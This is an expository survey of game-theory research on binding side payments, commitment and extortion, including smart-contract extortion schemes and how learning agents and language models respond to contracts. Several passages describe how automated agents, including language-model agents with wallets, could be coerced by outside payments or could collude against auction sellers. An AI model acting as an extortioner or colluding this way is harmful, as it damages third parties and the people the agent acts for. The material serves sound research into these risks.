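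Small changes in the payoffs can reverse this result. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0, the solo payoffs are still 3, and cooperation is possible. Coase's reasoning also holds when only one side causes harm, as when a steel mill pollutes a laundry. Payments can support a monopoly price if firms compete on price, but they can't support the best joint outcome if two firms compete on quantity. This sort of cooperation comes at the customers' expense, and Charness and colleagues warn that side contracts for collusion should be illegal.

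Promises can also spoil a game that already had a good equilibrium. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, Top and Left gives the highest total:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Row can promise to pay Column for choosing Centre: 2.1 if he plays Top, 3.1 if he plays Bottom, but only 0.1 if he plays Middle. Centre is then dominant for her, so he plays Middle and gets 2.9, while she gets 0.1 instead of 2. She chooses Centre because of the two larger promises, which he never has to pay. Column can do the same to him, so the efficient outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

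Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example based on Chicken, a game where each player wants the other to swerve:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total comes from Row swerving and Column going straight. But Row promises to pay Column 20 if that happens. Swerving while Column goes straight would now leave him with −19, which is worse than a crash, so going straight is his dominant strategy. Column then has to swerve and gets 0, which is less than she would have gotten without the promise.

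#### Three or more players

Jackson and Wilkie found that cooperation is easier to support with at least three players. Suppose player A wants to rule out one of A's own actions, and promises to pay each other player a large sum M if A takes it. With two players, the other can cancel this by promising to pay M back. With three, a player trying to cancel it alone would have to pay A 2M while receiving only M. The commitment therefore holds, and players can use such commitments to protect an agreement. The third player can be someone with no part in the game, much like a person who holds a deposit in escrow.

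With three or more players, every Nash equilibrium of the original game survives, as does any outcome that gives every player at least as much as some Nash equilibrium would. This supports cooperation less than it seems to, because bad equilibria survive too and the theorem doesn't predict which outcome the players will reach. Jackson and Wilkie also point out that if all but one of the players act together, they can cancel the remaining player's promises, and the problems of the two-player case return.

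Making offers in turn may also help cooperation. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who do this can achieve more of a certain type of efficiency than Jackson and Wilkie's players, who make their offers simultaneously.

### Computing the best commitment

If only one player can make promises, no other player's promises can interfere with them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who commits both to an action and to payments. They study such commitments partly because they are already common, for example when a company sets rules and bonuses for its staff. They also suggest that it may be good for automated agents to be able to make them, because they often make cooperation possible.

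What is best for the leader need not be good for anyone else, as one of their examples shows. Row is the leader, and his payoff still comes first:

| Column's choice | If Row plays Top | If Row plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, Row plays Bottom and Column plays Middle, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 2. If Row commits to playing Top one time in three and to paying Column 1 whenever the result is Bottom and Left, all three of Column's actions give her an average of 2/3. If she breaks the tie in his favour by playing Left, he averages 1/3. A slightly larger payment would make her strictly prefer Left. Row gains 1/3 from his commitment, and Column loses 4/3.

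Sauerberg and Oesterheld mainly ask how hard it is to find the leader's best commitment. In the *single* setting, only the leader commits, and the others then play the equilibrium that is best for the leader. In the *sequential* setting, the players commit one after another. Below, "fast" means the time needed grows manageably with the size of the game, and "hard" means NP-hard, as in Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's results on contracts.

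| | Leader commits to one action | Leader may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| **Two players** | Fast | Fast |
| **Three players, single** | Hard | Hard |
| **Three players, sequential** | Fast | Hard |
| **Any number, leader sends private recommendations** | Fast | Fast |

The three-player setting is hard even if the leader has only one action and so can influence the game only by paying. Even with two players, finding the best commitment is hard under standard assumptions if the leader is unsure of the follower's preferences. But these results are about finding the best possible commitment in the worst cases, and someone who wants to help or exploit two people in a small game needs much less than that.

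In the fast method for three players who commit in turn, the leader promises to pay Player 3 an enormous sum for whichever action hurts Player 2 most if Player 2 doesn't do what the leader wants. Player 2 obeys, so the leader never pays. The extortioner in Concord threatens Row in the same way, by promising to pay Column, but asks for money instead of an action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld present the leader's threat only as a step in their proof, but it means that the best use of binding payments can involve promising to pay one player to harm another.

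### Contracts that need everyone's consent

Jackson and Wilkie's players suffer because each can impose promises on the other. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell took a different approach with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such agents often fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them all, like players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers let them agree to binding transfers of reward that depend on what happens in their shared environment. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe the scheme, one agent proposes payments for everyone, and the others can only accept or reject them.

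The other agents can reject a contract, so a proposer who wants them to accept has to leave them at least as well off as they would be without one, but can keep any further gain. The proposer therefore profits by making the total reward as large as possible. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that every subgame perfect equilibrium is socially optimal if the agents can fully observe their environment and choose from a rich enough set of contracts. In experiments on several social dilemmas, they encountered practical problems in learning with contracts and devised a training method that produced high total rewards.

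*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also uses contracts that only move rewards between agents. It argues that contracts prescribing actions can be a burden, because an agent would have to specify what it would agree to for every combination of actions in every situation.

Geffner and colleagues extended the idea of consent to games in which all players can make promises. They begin with a simple safeguard that lets any player cancel all the promises after players announce them and return to the original game. This makes it possible to reach the highest total payoff whenever everyone can gain from it, but it also means the promises aren't really binding.

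Their alternative is to let players make small promises over many rounds. Each promise has an upper limit, and after each round the promises continue only if everyone agrees. They illustrate it with this game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both to play A. Playing B together would produce a total of 7, but Column would lose 3. A single round of unlimited promises would let Row exploit her. If he promises to pay her 2.1 for playing B when he plays A and 1.1 when they both play B, B becomes her dominant strategy. He gets 8.9 and she gets −1.9. The players reach the highest total, but Column would have preferred a game without promises.

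With a limit of 1 per round, Row can instead raise Column's reward for both playing B by 1 in each of six rounds. They then both play B and get 4 and 3. If Row stops early or tries something else, Column ends the negotiations and plays A. A single promise of at most 1 can't make that response irrational, because anyone who plays B against A loses 2. Row therefore does better by completing all six payments.

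Geffner and colleagues proved that, in any finite game, a small enough limit makes this possible for any division of the highest total payoff that gives every player more than the original equilibrium does. The original equilibrium must be robust enough to survive small changes in the payoffs. They say the vast majority of equilibria are. If one small promise can destroy the equilibrium, a player may be able to push the others into a worse outcome. The theorem also shows only that a good equilibrium exists. Players might not find it, or might disagree about how to divide the gains. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split.

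### Who can be kept from charging a fee

The two sides of this dispute mostly have different games in mind. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have reason to promise each other payments and are hard to extort, while the reverse is true in Concord. Both players in Concord already get 10, the highest payoff in the table, so neither can gain by promising the other money. Jackson and Wilkie's theorem therefore implies that the good equilibrium survives every promise the two players can make in Jackson and Wilkie's model. It becomes vulnerable only when someone can make a promise depend on a fee. Players in the model can't do this, because they make all their promises at the same time and those promises depend only on actions in the game.

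A supporter of binding payments can fairly conclude that the problem is the fee for keeping quiet. Varian's players pay for something they want, and they would lose nothing if nobody could charge such a fee. Giving everyone affected a veto would also protect the target. With Geffner and colleagues' protocol, Row could end the negotiations in Concord before small promises added up to a dangerous one.

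But the protocol binds only the people who use it. An outsider can still deploy a side contract that pays Column for playing Left, and Column would gladly accept. Row, who needs the veto, isn't a party to that contract. Banning harmful rewards is no simpler, because a promise to pay for Left can look the same whether Left means cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma or ruining the result in Concord. Telling them apart requires knowing the players' payoffs. A ban on the fee would have to stop contracts from checking whether someone has paid. On a blockchain, a payment is just another event that a contract can check, so anyone who can write Varian's contract can also write the extortioner's.

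## Whether automated agents are exposed and would pay

An extortioner who threatens to pay a reward can't afford many refusals. With a demand of c₁ and a pledge of c₂, an outsider's threat is worth making only if the chance of acceptance is higher than

c₂/(c₁ + c₂).

The outsider in the Concord example, who demands 2 and pledges 3, breaks even if targets give in 60% of the time. Column needs about 78% in the version where she makes the threat herself, because a refusal costs her more. Ramírez and colleagues don't calculate these rates, but the rates follow from the payoffs they give.

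A spammer loses almost nothing when people ignore a message, so one reply in thousands can be enough. An outsider making Concord offers would lose money on each refusal. If it made 100 offers and half the targets paid, it would collect 100 and pay out 150, and it would have to lock up 300 beforehand to make all the pledges believable. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that bots could search blockchain data for vulnerable interactions and submit threats automatically, much as they now search for MEV. That would make targets cheaper to find but would not reduce the cost of each refusal.

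If an automated target runs on software that anyone can download or rent, an extortioner can test the threat on a private copy many times before risking any money, which isn't possible with a human target.

The target's decision also depends on how the payee responds to the reward. Suppose Column would ignore it half the time. A refusal then costs the outsider only 1.5 on average, and the break-even rate falls to 43%. But Row loses only 2 on average by refusing, which equals the fee, so he has no reason to pay. In general, Row should pay a fee of c₁ only if paying raises the chance that Column plays Right by more than c₁/4, or 50 percentage points for a fee of 2. This condition applies even if Column makes mistakes or is still learning.

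### Programs that learn by repeated play

Many programs learn by trying things and doing more of what has worked, rather than by reasoning backwards from the last move. In *Game Manipulators*, Ramírez and colleagues simulated how such learners respond to an extortioner. They used their game between the makers and buyers of an unhealthy product, in which the two players, Row and Column, get 10 each if nobody interferes.

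The extortioner demands 3 from Row and pledges that, if Row refuses, he will be paid 2 for playing Top. If Row reasons backwards from the end of the game, he pays the extortioner, because paying leaves him with 7 and refusing leaves him with 6.

The simulations used two learning rules, multiplicative weights and the replicator dynamic. Under multiplicative weights, each player starts with equal weights on all their plans. After every round, the player multiplies each plan's weight by 1 plus half of what that plan would have earned, then chooses plans in proportion to their weights. The replicator dynamic, which comes from evolutionary theory, is a set of equations in which a plan becomes more common when it earns more than the average. Multiplicative weights approaches the replicator dynamic as its steps become very small.

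Under both rules, Row learned to refuse and ended up with 6. It made no difference whether Column or an outsider made the threat.

The table gives Row's payoffs from his two sensible plans. His other two plans, paying and then playing Top or refusing and then playing Bottom, each earn 1 less than the plan in the table with the same payment decision, whatever Column does. Each column heading gives Column's response to a payment, then her response to a refusal.

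| | Left, Left | Left, Right | Right, Left | Right, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay, then Bottom** | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| **Refuse, then Top** | 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 |

At first Column is equally likely to follow any of her four plans, so Row earns 8.5 on average by refusing and 4.5 by paying. He soon stops paying. Column then learns to answer his refusal with Left, because he now plays Top, which lowers his payoff to 6.

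Paying now earns Row 7 only if Column responds with Right. If she does so with probability r, paying earns him 2 + 5r on average, which is more than 6 only if r is above 4/5. She never learns to respond with Right that often. Once Row has stopped paying, her response to a payment no longer affects what she earns, so she stops improving it. In the simulations, she ended up with a mixture of the two plans in which she responds to a refusal with Left.

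The arithmetic of the first rule shows how little time she has. When an outsider makes the threat, each round in which Row pays and plays Bottom multiplies the odds of her answering a payment with Right by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she needs four such rounds to pass four to one. But Row follows that plan only a quarter of the time at the start, and less and less often afterwards. (This assumes that the payoffs enter the formula without any rescaling, as the paper prints it.)

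Row is still harmed if he refuses, because he gets less than the 10 he got before anyone threatened him. An outside extortioner also loses 2 in every round, so Ramírez and colleagues conclude that the extortioner would have done better making no offer. But Column gains even from a refusal, and so profits from targets who never learn to pay.

The refusals also don't show that the learners saw through the threat. Ramírez and colleagues simulated four scenarios, and the learners refused in all of them, though refusing was Row's best choice in only two.

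#### Why a smaller demand might succeed

These results come from one base game, one demand, one pledge and, for multiplicative weights, one step size. The step size probably matters least, because the replicator dynamic gives the same result with very small steps, but the size of the demand matters a great deal.

Let r be the chance that Column answers a payment with Right, as before, and let s be the chance that she answers a refusal with Right. Paying is better for Row if

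5(r − s) > c₁ + c₂ − 1.

With a demand of 3 and a pledge of 2, r must exceed s by 0.8 for Row to pay. If the extortioner demands only 1, a difference of 0.4 is enough. Under the replicator dynamic, if all of both players' plans start out equally common, r starts at 0.5 and can only rise, because Row prefers Bottom whenever he has paid, and Right is her best answer to Bottom. As long as Row keeps refusing, he plays Top increasingly often, so s eventually falls towards zero. The difference then passes 0.4, and Row goes back to paying.

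The same reasoning applies to the Concord example with its demand of 2, where r must exceed s by 0.5. Column's best response is always Right after a payment and Left after a refusal, so r rises above 0.5 immediately and s falls for as long as Row refuses. Under the replicator dynamic, a learner that starts without preferences would end up paying in this game, which Ramírez and colleagues later used to illustrate the scheme.

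Experience should also help the extortioner. Suppose the two agents have played the original production game for a long time before the threat arrives, and Column keeps playing Right out of habit. Row refuses at first and gets 11. Column then learns to answer refusals with Left, and Row's payoff drops to 6. But Column still plays Right after a payment, so paying now earns Row nearly 7, even with the original demand of 3.

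We therefore can't assume that learning programs are safe from extortion. But the extortioner has to pay the reward in every round until the target gives in, and a target that meets the threat only once has no chance to learn. The simulated learners also have more information than real ones would, because the rule updates every plan after every round. This requires Row to know how Column would have responded to the payment Row didn't make.

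### Agents that pay each other

The learners in these simulations respond to money that someone else has promised. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) asked whether users of such agents would also want them to make payments. In their model, each user first sets how much their agent will pay each of the other agents after each possible combination of actions. The agents then play many rounds, taking the payments into account.

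The results hold for any "no-regret" algorithm, including multiplicative weights. An algorithm's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking the best single action. In a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents learn to defect and each user gets 1/3. The first user then has her agent pay the second agent slightly more than 1/3 whenever it cooperates. The second agent learns to cooperate, while the first continues to defect. The users' combined payoff triples, but the first user now gets nearly 5/3 and the second gets only slightly more than before.

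Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in a wide range of games at least one user gains by making payments, so having nobody pay is unstable. With two players, they find that payments leave both better off than no payments would, but this result concerns equilibria in which both choose their policies. A single unanswered offer can still do harm, as in the production game, where Column's promise of 2 for playing Top lowers Row's payoff by 4.

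Kolumbus and colleagues take auctions as their main case. Automated bidding dominates online advertising, an industry they put at more than 1% of US GDP, and they cite evidence from large auction datasets that bidders' behaviour mostly fits no-regret learning. They show that bidders in a second-price auction can capture nearly all the value, leaving the seller with almost no revenue. In a first-price auction with two bidders, the seller's revenue is low but not zero.

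A very small payment can eliminate the seller's revenue in a second-price auction. Suppose one bidder values an advertising slot at 10 and the other at 6. If both bid what the slot is worth to them, the first wins and pays 6. The second gets nothing, so a payment of 0.01 is enough to make it bid zero, provided it still expects the first to bid 10. The seller's revenue then falls from 6 to zero.

An extortioner could use this against the seller by demanding 1 and pledging to pay the losing bidder 0.01 for bidding zero if the seller refuses. The seller stands to lose 6, and the extortioner needs an acceptance rate of about 1% to break even. The pledge in Concord has to be much larger because Column gives up 2 by playing Left, while the losing bidder gives up nothing by bidding zero.

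But the seller would have a good reason not to pay, because the fee would stop only the extortioner. The bidders' own users could still make the same arrangement, and many would want to.

Kolumbus and colleagues' results support one part of the extortion scheme, that agents of this kind will change what they do for a fairly small reward. But they don't study fees of this sort. In their model, the players make the payments, which depend only on what the agents do in the underlying game, so nobody can make a payment conditional on whether someone has met a demand. Their results are also theorems about long-run behaviour, and payment policies must stay fixed long enough for the agents to adapt.

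### How people respond to binding demands

People often reject money when they find an offer unfair. The standard test is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder either accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with little or nothing. Proposers offer 40–50% on average, and responders are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less, although someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount.

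Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, added binding demands to this game. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena, Germany, played 16 rounds, each with a different partner. Each pair divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

Each of the three versions had 96 students. In the first, an ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer could not see the lowest offer the responder would accept. In the second, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. In the third, both players could commit at the same time.

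A responder who can set a binding minimum has nearly all the bargaining power. If she commits to 10, a selfish proposer can do no better than offer it and keep the 2 he would have got anyway. No responder committed to 10, and the average commitment was about 6.4, close to an equal split. Responders demanded less than proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game took for themselves.

The commitments still helped responders, who by the last round earned about 2.3 to 2.4 euros more in the two commitment versions than in the ordinary game. Pairs in those versions were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to reach an agreement, and by the late rounds almost all did. Chlaß and Miettinen consider several explanations and favour two. People may repay others for leaving them good options, or they may care about having as much freedom of choice as the other player.

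They also describe an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose the minimum offer they would accept and a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make the demand believable, as Schelling's argument implies. But many responders chose a penalty too small to bind them.

An extortioner's demand similarly divides the target's potential loss. In Concord, Row stands to lose 4. Paying a fee of 2 saves him half of that, while paying 3.5 saves him only 0.5, or 12.5%. If people treated the two situations alike, they would often refuse fees above 3.2, which would save Row less than 20% of the loss.

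Extortion probably makes refusal more attractive than that comparison suggests. The students were dividing an experimenter's money, whereas the extortioner wants something that Row already has. Refusing also takes 3 away from the extortioner and leaves Column better off by 1. But the students faced small stakes and were deciding for themselves. A manager who has to protect a company's income might be less willing to lose money on principle.

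These findings concern bargaining over a shared sum, so they don't establish an acceptance rate for extortion. But they suggest that an extortioner facing people should demand much less than the theoretical maximum, which raises the share of targets who must accept for the extortioner to break even. With a pledge of 2.5, for example, reducing the demand in Concord from 3.5 to 1 raises that share from 42% to 71%.

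Delegating the decision to a program could remove some of this resistance. A program that only maximises its owner's income would pay 3.5 to avoid losing 4.

### What language models do with contracts

Language models are more flexible than the learners in these simulations because they can read a description of an unfamiliar game and a contract, and work out a reply without practice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where individual incentives work against cooperation. Without any help, all six defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length before answering.

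One of the games was a Prisoner's Dilemma, and another was a three-player game about contributing to a common fund. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a price between $2 and $5, and the lower one earns a bonus at the expense of the higher. The Trust Game has these payoffs:

| | Share | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Don't invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Keeping the money is the second player's dominant strategy. The first player has no dominant strategy and should refuse to invest, but only because he can predict that the second player will keep the money.

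Tewolde and colleagues then added four methods of supporting cooperation: playing repeatedly with the same partner, seeing new partners' past behaviour, handing the decision to a mediator, and agreeing on contracts with payments that depend on each player's actions. Contracts and mediators worked best among the capable models. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when partners changed. Cooperation under these methods increased in a simulated population where more successful models became more common.

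The models explained most of their choices at least partly by their own payoffs and by what rational players would do. The extortion scheme works on a target who reasons this way and makes the same kind of prediction as the first player in the Trust Game. In Concord, Row has to foresee that Column will take the reward, then compare 8 with 6. A model that can explain why it should sign a contract for mutual benefit can probably do this too.

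The evidence is only indirect, however. These games are famous, so a model may have learned the standard answers from its training data. The models also had selfish goals in the experiment, and a model instructed to be fair, or never to pay extortioners, might behave differently.

Extortion is also impossible in these four games because paying one player to act differently would either benefit the other players or not affect them. In the Trust Game, for instance, rewarding the second player for sharing would lead the first to invest and get 10 instead of 4.

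Research on how models bargain gives less reason to expect careful decisions. *CT-Bench* is a set of bargaining tasks in which language models negotiate their own contracts, in forms ranging from formal code to ordinary language. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that models of various sizes performed poorly on these tasks when the parties were in unequal positions. The positions in extortion are very unequal, because one party sets the terms and the other can only accept or refuse. Poor bargaining could lead a model to pay too much, but it could equally lead it to refuse a fee worth paying, in which case the extortioner loses money.

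Earlier models might have been more likely to pay. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, cites a finding by Fontana and colleagues (2025) that older language models were unusually forgiving in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and retaliated less than people do. A target that doesn't retaliate is unlikely to refuse out of spite. *CoopEval* also cites more recent research which found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less and take advantage of others more often. Such models may not act as if they owe an extortioner anything, but selfishness wouldn't make them willing to lose money by refusing an affordable fee.

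### Funds, contracts and visible actions

An agent can be exposed to extortion without being able to pay. If it is only permitted to place bids, it cannot accept a demand, so the extortioner's contract will reward the payee. The agent suffers the harm, and the extortioner loses the pledge. Extortion is profitable only if the target can receive the demand and has the authority to spend money on it.

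Advertising bidders often lack the authority to pay a fee or respond to a side payment. As Kolumbus and colleagues describe, users set the agents' objectives and allowed actions, so an agent can do either only if someone has set it up to do so. An agent that counts only advertising revenue would ignore even a large reward for bidding zero.

Trading bots on Ethereum come much closer to meeting the conditions. They control funds, act without anyone's approval, and can call any smart contract. They can pay a fee with an ordinary transaction, so they don't need a special payment system. Their actions on the blockchain are also visible to the contract that would have to check them. But bots that compete for the same trade are poor targets because their interests are largely opposed. Software that benefits from an existing arrangement, such as two programs that share the work of running a market,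 would be a better target.

A language model with a blockchain wallet could do what a trading bot does, and could also understand a demand written in ordinary language, which most bots can't. According to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, such agents now act for people and organisations with increasing independence, but their use of contracts that they negotiate and carry out themselves remains largely unexplored. A program can enforce a formal contract automatically, but a contract in ordinary language needs somebody to interpret it, so how firmly the pledge binds depends on that person's judgment.

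A smart contract also couldn't detect many of the things agents do. If two agents negotiate the price of a hotel room by private message, the contract can't check whether one of them held out for a discount. The extortioner could rely on a person or service to report what happened, but the target might then hope to dispute the report or bribe whoever makes it.

Commitments between AI agents could still become more common because they are useful. Ramírez and colleagues argue that smart contracts can make extortion easier by letting agents commit credibly, and they cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues (2025) in support. Tewolde and colleagues cite the same work on the danger that advanced agents will fail to cooperate, and they propose contracts as part of the remedy. Both concerns can be right. An agent that can sign a payment contract to escape a Prisoner's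 Dilemma has most of what it needs to pay an extortioner in Concord.

None of these studies measured whether a language model would pay. The simulations in *Game Manipulators* used much simpler learners, and the four methods in *CoopEval* don't include a demand for a fee. A direct test would take few resources. Researchers could give one model Row's position and another Column's, describe the contract, and vary the fee from 0.5 to 3.5 while keeping the pledge at 3. The extortioner would need 86% of targets to pay at the lowest fee and 46% at the highest.

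The test would also have to record Column's choices, because a model playing Row has good reason to refuse if Column may not take the reward. It should use unfamiliar payoffs and stories, so that the models can't recognise a textbook game, and compare models playing each other for the first time with models that have played together before. It should also vary Row's instructions, since a model told only to earn as much as possible may pay readily, while one that must also consider its owner's reputation or future dealings may not.

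## What a target can do: counter-offers, prior agreements and refusal

Row can also respond to a threatened reward with binding contracts of his own, either to outweigh the reward or to make himself unable to pay the fee. So far, his only choices have been to pay the fee or accept the consequences of refusing.

### Outbidding the extortioner

In *Game Manipulators*, Ramírez and colleagues let Row respond to the threat in their production game with an offer of his own. The outsider demands 3 and pledges that, if Row refuses, it will pay him 2 for playing Top. Row announces that he will refuse and will then pay Column 2 for playing Right. That leads to this game:

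| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 14 | 9, 15 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 6 | 8, 12 |

The outsider's reward makes Top dominant for Row, and Row's offer makes Right dominant for Column. Row gets 9, compared with 7 if he pays the fee and 6 if he refuses without a counter-offer. Row in effect passes the outsider's money on to Column, who gets 15, and the outsider loses 2.

The simulated players reached this outcome under both learning rules. The learners had also refused without the counter-offer, so its effect was to change Column's response, which raised Row's payoff from 6 to 9.

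Row offered more than he needed to. When Row plays Top, Column loses only 1 by playing Right instead of Left, so any offer above 1 would have worked, and Row could have kept almost 10. The published conditions also rule out offers of 3 or more, because one inequality includes the outsider's reward on only one side. When the reward is included on both sides, any offer below 4 leaves Row better off than paying the fee.

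Ramírez and colleagues don't work out a counter-offer for Concord, but their payoffs are enough to calculate one. The outsider demands 2 from Row and pledges 3 to Column for playing Left. If Row refuses, Column gets 11 from Left and 10 from Right, so Row can keep her playing Right by offering her just over 1. That leaves him with just under 9, compared with 8 after paying the outsider.

In general, if the outsider demands a fee of c₁ and pledges c₂, Row's counter-offer must exceed c₂ − 2, so it costs less than the fee only if c₂ is below c₁ + 2. When the fee is 2, a pledge above 4 makes the counter-offer cost more than the fee. For example, if the outsider pledges 5, Row must offer Column just over 3 to keep it on Right, and does better to pay the fee.

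The outsider's plan can also fail if the pledge is above 6, because the players can then profit together by having Row refuse the demand. With a pledge of 7, for example, Column gets 15 from Left and Row gets 6. Column can pay Row 4.5 for refusing, which leaves each of them with 10.5. An outsider who demands 2 from players able to make contracts therefore has to pledge between 4 and 6.

The counter-offer has a serious drawback in Concord, because Column and the outsider could agree in advance to make the threat and share what Row pays Column. The outsider loses nothing by making the threat, since Column plays Right and is owed nothing. In the production game the outsider lost 2, because the reward was for Row's own action. Column gains just over 1 from the threat, and would gain nearly 2 if the pledge were just under 4.

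### Rival extortioners

Ramírez and colleagues also add a second outsider to the production game, who arrives after the first has threatened Row but before he decides. The second outsider demands 2 from the first. If the first doesn't pay and Row then refuses the first outsider's demand, the second will pay Column 2 for playing Right. The two outcomes are:

| | Row | Column | First outsider | Second outsider |
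|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The first pays the second, and Row pays the first** | 7 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| **Neither pays** | 11 | 15 | −2 | −2 |

If the first outsider doesn't pay, Row can refuse and collect his reward for Top while Column still plays Right. The first outsider would rather keep 1 than lose 2, so it pays the second outsider. Row then pays the same fee as before, and the two outsiders share it.

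The second outsider could demand almost 5 from the first, since that is the difference between the first outsider's gain of 3 and its loss of 2. If it demanded more than 3, the first would lose money overall. Row therefore benefits from the rivalry only if the prospect of it discourages the first threat.

The simulations included only Row and Column, with the payoffs they would face if the first outsider had refused to pay. The learners settled on Top and Right, which means refusal. Ramírez and colleagues conclude that the second threat is credible, but they find the result paradoxical. The same learners refuse the first outsider anyway, so the first outsider has no profit to protect. It would be wrong to pay the second outsider, because paying would increase its own loss from 2 to 4.

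Two outsiders might instead threaten Row directly. In Concord, paying one doesn't cancel the other's pledge, so he has to pay both or neither. Two fees of 1.5 would leave him with 7, which is better than 6, but two fees of 2.5 would leave him with 5. If each outsider pledged 3, a counter-offer would have to beat both pledges and would cost just over 4, as much as the harm it prevented. A target who can't tell how many more extortioners will appear doesn't know whether paying a fee will prevent the harm.

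### Agreements made before the decision

Row can get a better price from Column by approaching her before he answers the outsider. If he pays the outsider's fee, she gets only 10, so he can offer her a token payment to bind herself to playing Right and promise to refuse the outsider if she agrees. She then gets slightly more than 10, and he keeps almost 10. If he waits until after he has refused, she can already get 11 by playing Left, so she'll want more than 1 to play Right.

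The agreement has to bind Column, because once Row has refused, Column gains c₂ − 2 by breaking it. The penalty must therefore be above 1 for a pledge of 3, or above 3 for a pledge of 5. Column never pays the penalty if she keeps the agreement, so a larger pledge increases the deposit she has to lock up but doesn't directly raise the agreement's price. A pledge between 4 and 6 defeats the counter-offer but doesn't defeat the agreement.

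Column may want more than a token payment for signing an agreement if she thinks Row might refuse anyway. If she puts the chance of refusal at one half, she expects 10.5 without an agreement and will want at least 0.5 to sign one.

The outsider might also see the agreement and pledge enough to cover the penalty. Row can protect himself by having Column pay the penalty to him. With a penalty of 4, the outsider would have to pledge more than 6 to make Column play Left. Row would then get 6 from the game and 4 from Column, for a total of 10, the same as he would get if nobody had interfered.

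Both players in Concord are possible targets, so they have good reason to exchange such promises before anyone threatens them. They give up little by doing so, since Row already wants to play Bottom and Column already wants to play Right. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes simple commitments of this kind, in which a player rules out some of their own actions whatever the others do, and notes that they cannot bring about mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such commitments are enough in Concord because the players only have to promise what they would do anyway.

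When the target would receive the reward, Row doesn't need an agreement with Column. In the version of Concord where the outsider offers him 3 for playing Top, he would gain 1 by taking it. He can lock up a deposit of more than 1 that he loses if he plays Top. Column can see that the reward no longer tempts him, so she keeps playing Right.

These agreements work best when the target knows who might receive a reward and for what. A firm can't, for example, sign contracts with thousands of anonymous traders. The penalty also discourages Column from switching to Left for an ordinary reason, such as a change in her own costs.

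### Refusing in advance

Row can also commit to never paying by locking up a deposit that he loses if he gives in to any extortioner. An outsider who sees the deposit before making the threat expects to pay 3 to Column and collect nothing from Row, so the outsider makes no threat and Row keeps his 10. The deposit has to be larger than what Row would save by giving in. In Concord, he loses at most 4 by refusing, so a deposit of 4 is enough for any fee.

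A refusal policy doesn't need Column's consent or any knowledge of who the payee would be. But it depends on the outsider seeing it in time. The table below shows what Row and the outsider get if each has to choose without seeing the other's choice:

| | Outsider stays silent | Outsider makes the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Row binds himself to refuse** | 10, 0 | 6, −3 |
| **Row remains free to pay** | 10, 0 | 8, 2 |

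Here, binding himself helps Row only by changing what the outsider does. If the outsider stays silent either way, it doesn't change Row's payoff, and if the outsider makes the threat either way, it lowers his payoff by 2.

The policy also fails against anyone who gains from being refused, as Column does when she makes the threat herself in the production game. An outsider could also gain from a refusal in Concord by first placing a bet that pays 4 if Column plays Left. After a refusal, it would collect 4 from the bet and pay Column 3, for a gain of 1.

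People do bind themselves to refuse when they can, but the responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's bargaining experiment did so less than theory predicts.

### Who commits first, and to what

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, compared different kinds of commitment and different orders of making them. They use "extortion" more broadly than Ramírez and colleagues, for a set of commitments in which each player has made the best one available given the earlier ones. This is one of their examples:

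| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

Left is dominant for Column, and Row's best response is Top, so each gets 2. But suppose Column can first commit to answering Top with Right and Bottom with Left. Row then gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so he plays Bottom and she gets 3. She couldn't get 3 by committing to a single action, since Left would still give her 2 and Right would give her 1.

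Harrenstein and colleagues proved that in two-player games with commitments of this kind, committing first is never worse than committing second. This doesn't hold for simpler commitments. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock loses, but could win by committing to play whatever beats the opponent's move.

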